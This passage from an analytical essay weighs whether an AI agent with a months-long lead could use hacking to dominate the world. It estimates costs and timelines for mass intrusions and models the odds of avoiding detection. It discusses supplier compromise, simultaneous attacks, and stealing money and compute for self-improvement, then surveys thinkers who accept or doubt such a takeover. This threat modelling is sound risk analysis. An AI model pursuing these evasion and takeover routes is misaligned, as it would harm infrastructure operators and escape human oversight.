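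But the nearest rivals of a leading closed model are other closed models, and they are much less than six months behind. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, and in October the top two models had the same score. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is only weak evidence about a hostile agent, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and most of its users didn't want to cause a catastrophe. The match between the two models is more informative, because a single agent would be six months ahead of everyone only if the other leading companies had nothing as good or weren't using it for defence.

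A lead of a few months can still be decisive against a particular target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Defenders with only the older model to search for weaknesses might have concluded that the network was safe.

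### What an agent could do in 200 days

Zero Energy also gives a rough price for breaking into a well-defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 1,000 copies could break into 10,000 similar networks in about six and a half days, for about $1.7 million.

Real networks would take longer to break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If each real network took ten times as long, the 10,000 break-ins would take 64 days and cost $17 million, which is still cheap for a government or a successful criminal gang.

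Suppose also that the agent first spends 20 days finding flaws and building exploits. After getting in, it needs another 75 days to reach and understand the control systems, about what a very fast learner might have needed in Sandworm's place. The total is then:

20 + 64 + 75 = 159 days

A lead of six and a half months is about 200 days, so the agent would be ready about 40 days before its lead ran out. If every step took twice as long, it would need 318 days, and rivals with equally good models would have been searching for the same flaws for almost four months before it was ready. The plan is therefore feasible only if the agent is fast at every step.

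Avoiding detection is harder than finishing in time. If defenders have a constant chance of noticing the agent each day, Mandiant's figures imply the following for 10,000 networks that the agent holds for the 75 days of study:

| Median time to detection | Discoveries on the first day | Networks still undetected after 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all break-ins) | 483 | 244 |
| 122 days (espionage) | 57 | 6,530 |
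| 400 days (about as long as BRICKSTORM) | 17 | 8,780 |

Even at the slowest rate of detection, 17 organisations would find the agent on the first day. This estimate assumes a constant chance of detection, which probably puts the discoveries too early, and a superior agent should leave fewer traces than the human intruders in Mandiant's cases. But to expect less than one discovery in 75 days, the agent would need its chance of being found on each network over that period to be below one in 10,000.

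One discovery would not end the campaign, because the investigators would still have to realise what they had found and warn everyone else. CERT Polska needed more than three months to investigate a single heat plant. Dozens of discoveries a week would be much harder to miss, so the agent's time limit is more likely to come from defenders noticing the campaign than from rivals catching up.

### What could make a short lead enough

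The agent could avoid most of this exposure by breaking into suppliers. A faulty update from one supplier, CrowdStrike, reached 8.5 million machines. In 2025, according to Kutscher, attackers broke into firms that provide software over the internet, stole keys and passwords, and used them to enter the systems of the firms' customers. At the espionage rate of detection, an agent inside one supplier has a 65% chance of staying hidden for 75 days, and an agent inside five has about a 12% chance of staying hidden in all of them. Important suppliers presumably defend themselves better than the average victim, but the agent would need to break into far fewer of them.

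Attacking every target at once would also help, because it wouldn't matter if the exploit stopped working afterward. If all the victims lose their computers in the same hour, none of them can learn from the others. Recovery would also be slow, because the attacker could destroy backups, as ransomware gangs already do, and only a limited number of people can help with repairs. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a wave of serious flaws in October 2026 was enough to strain these responders.

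A simultaneous attack would be noticed, however, and would expose most of the agent's secret exploits. It suits an agent that wants to cause damage much better than one that wants to stay in control. It could extend the agent's lead if it hit rival AI companies too. If the attack stopped their work for 90 days, the 40 days remaining in the example would become 130.

An agent could instead steal money, and a few successful attacks can yield a lot. Lambert mentions the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals in October 2026 amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars, but cautions that this industry has a long history of thefts. At Zero Energy's median price, one billion dollars would pay for about six million break-ins, so a successful thief would soon have all the money it needed for hacking.

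In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one reader suggested that a project could eventually dominate the world by stealing wealth faster than the economy grows. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year and grows by roughly 3%, so the project would have to steal more than about $3 trillion a year. An agent that stole $2 billion every month would take $24 billion a year, less than 1% of that amount. Banks and governments can also freeze stolen money once they know where it is. Paul Christiano thought that even a firm that became dominant honestly would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing the world's resources without serious consequences.

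Stolen computing power is more promising, because the agent could use it to build a better version of itself. Suppose it starts six and a half months ahead and the extra computers double the speed of its research. After a year it has made two years' progress while its rivals have made one, so its lead has grown to eighteen and a half months. This is the best route from hacking to a lasting advantage, but most of the advantage would come from the agent's ability to improve itself. It would also have to hide a year of heavy use from the computers' owners, who could notice it in their electricity bills.

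The agent's rivals could respond with force. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to dominating them, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres, and that such sabotage would be relatively easy. The threat works best against a project whose data centres are known, and would work less well against an agent spread across thousands of hacked machines. But such an agent might find it harder to train a better model, which usually requires concentrated computing.

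### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares

Bostrom's version depends mostly on the discovery claim. If an agent were better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, defenders could not find the flaws it exploits before it did, and rivals could do little to undo its gains. Critics reply that the rest of civilisation will also have AI, and the close scores of the leading models in 2026 support this reply.

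Bostrom answers that an AI might improve so fast, over days or weeks, that a project only a few months behind would never catch up. All the measured gaps come from a period of slower progress, so they can't rule this out. In the discussion of her post, Katja Grace objected that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its improvement comes mostly from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

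Yudkowsky and Soares put more emphasis on a permanent advantage, which they think an AI could gain in many ways besides hacking. Grace's readers debated a historical parallel, the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Some objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with one faction taking the AI's advice.

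That is a reasonable defence of their conclusion, but it means accepting that hacking alone would not be enough. Critics can add that each further route has its own obstacles. An agent that needs human allies, for example, has to find them, keep them loyal and avoid people who would report it.

### Barak and Edelman

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI would surpass humans at hacking but would not dominate them. One reason they gave was that an AI with long-term ambitions would face humans who also had powerful AI tools, including tools for writing software with proofs of security. The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 libraries in 2026 fit this prediction well, although such proofs still cover very little of the world's infrastructure.

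Barak and Edelman also dispute that the upper hand would be permanent. Taking over the world requires plans that last for years and involve huge numbers of people, whose reactions are hard to predict. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a better model helps a lot for the next few days but very little for next month. They think superior intelligence would bring a large advantage in engineering and a much smaller one in long-range strategy.

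Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on military entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, despite earning about three times as much. If intelligence were the key to leadership, they argue, companies would choose much cleverer leaders. But these scores fall within the ordinary human range, so they are a poor guide to a mind far outside it.

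Supporters of the premise can point to chess. Teams of humans and programs used to beat programs alone, but Barak and Edelman acknowledge that the humans later became superfluous. One of Grace's readers recalled that in 2014 a grandmaster helped by an older program lost 3.5 to 0.5 to the best program of the day. People defending computer systems with tools six months out of date might be in a similar position. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that the AI needs only one brilliant strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails.

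Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger against lasting power than against a sudden attack. The 159-day plan consists mainly of technical tasks whose success or failure is clear within hours or weeks, and they expect AI to excel at such tasks. Their doubts apply to what comes afterwards, when governments, armies and companies start to respond.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They reject a sudden takeoff and think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says the main disagreement is over whether greater capability automatically brings greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think it doesn't, because institutions decide what an AI may control. They dispute the last two claims in the chain, effect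 and permanence.

One of their reasons is that AI cannot learn high-stakes work quickly in the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous, whereas a program can teach itself chess in hours. Also, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. An agent that wanted to run a country's power grid would face both problems. An agent that only wanted to break the grid would not need to be as reliable, because it could fail 99 times and still succeed on the hundredth attempt.

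In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the two researchers largely accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They base their case about misuse on the offence-defence balance instead. They argue that fuzzers have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding some flaws, and that making them freely available helped defenders, who can test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can.

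That precedent is less reassuring than it sounds. Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors, but they did not significantly reduce how long those errors stayed in code, and a fuzzer cannot break into a network and decide what to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect a rough transition that puts schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they want governments to pay for better defences for them.

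They also argue that restricting access to the best models can delay rivals by only a few months. If they are right, one agent would struggle to keep an advantage. But badly defended hospitals and power companies would also have only those few months to prepare before many other attackers gained the same abilities.
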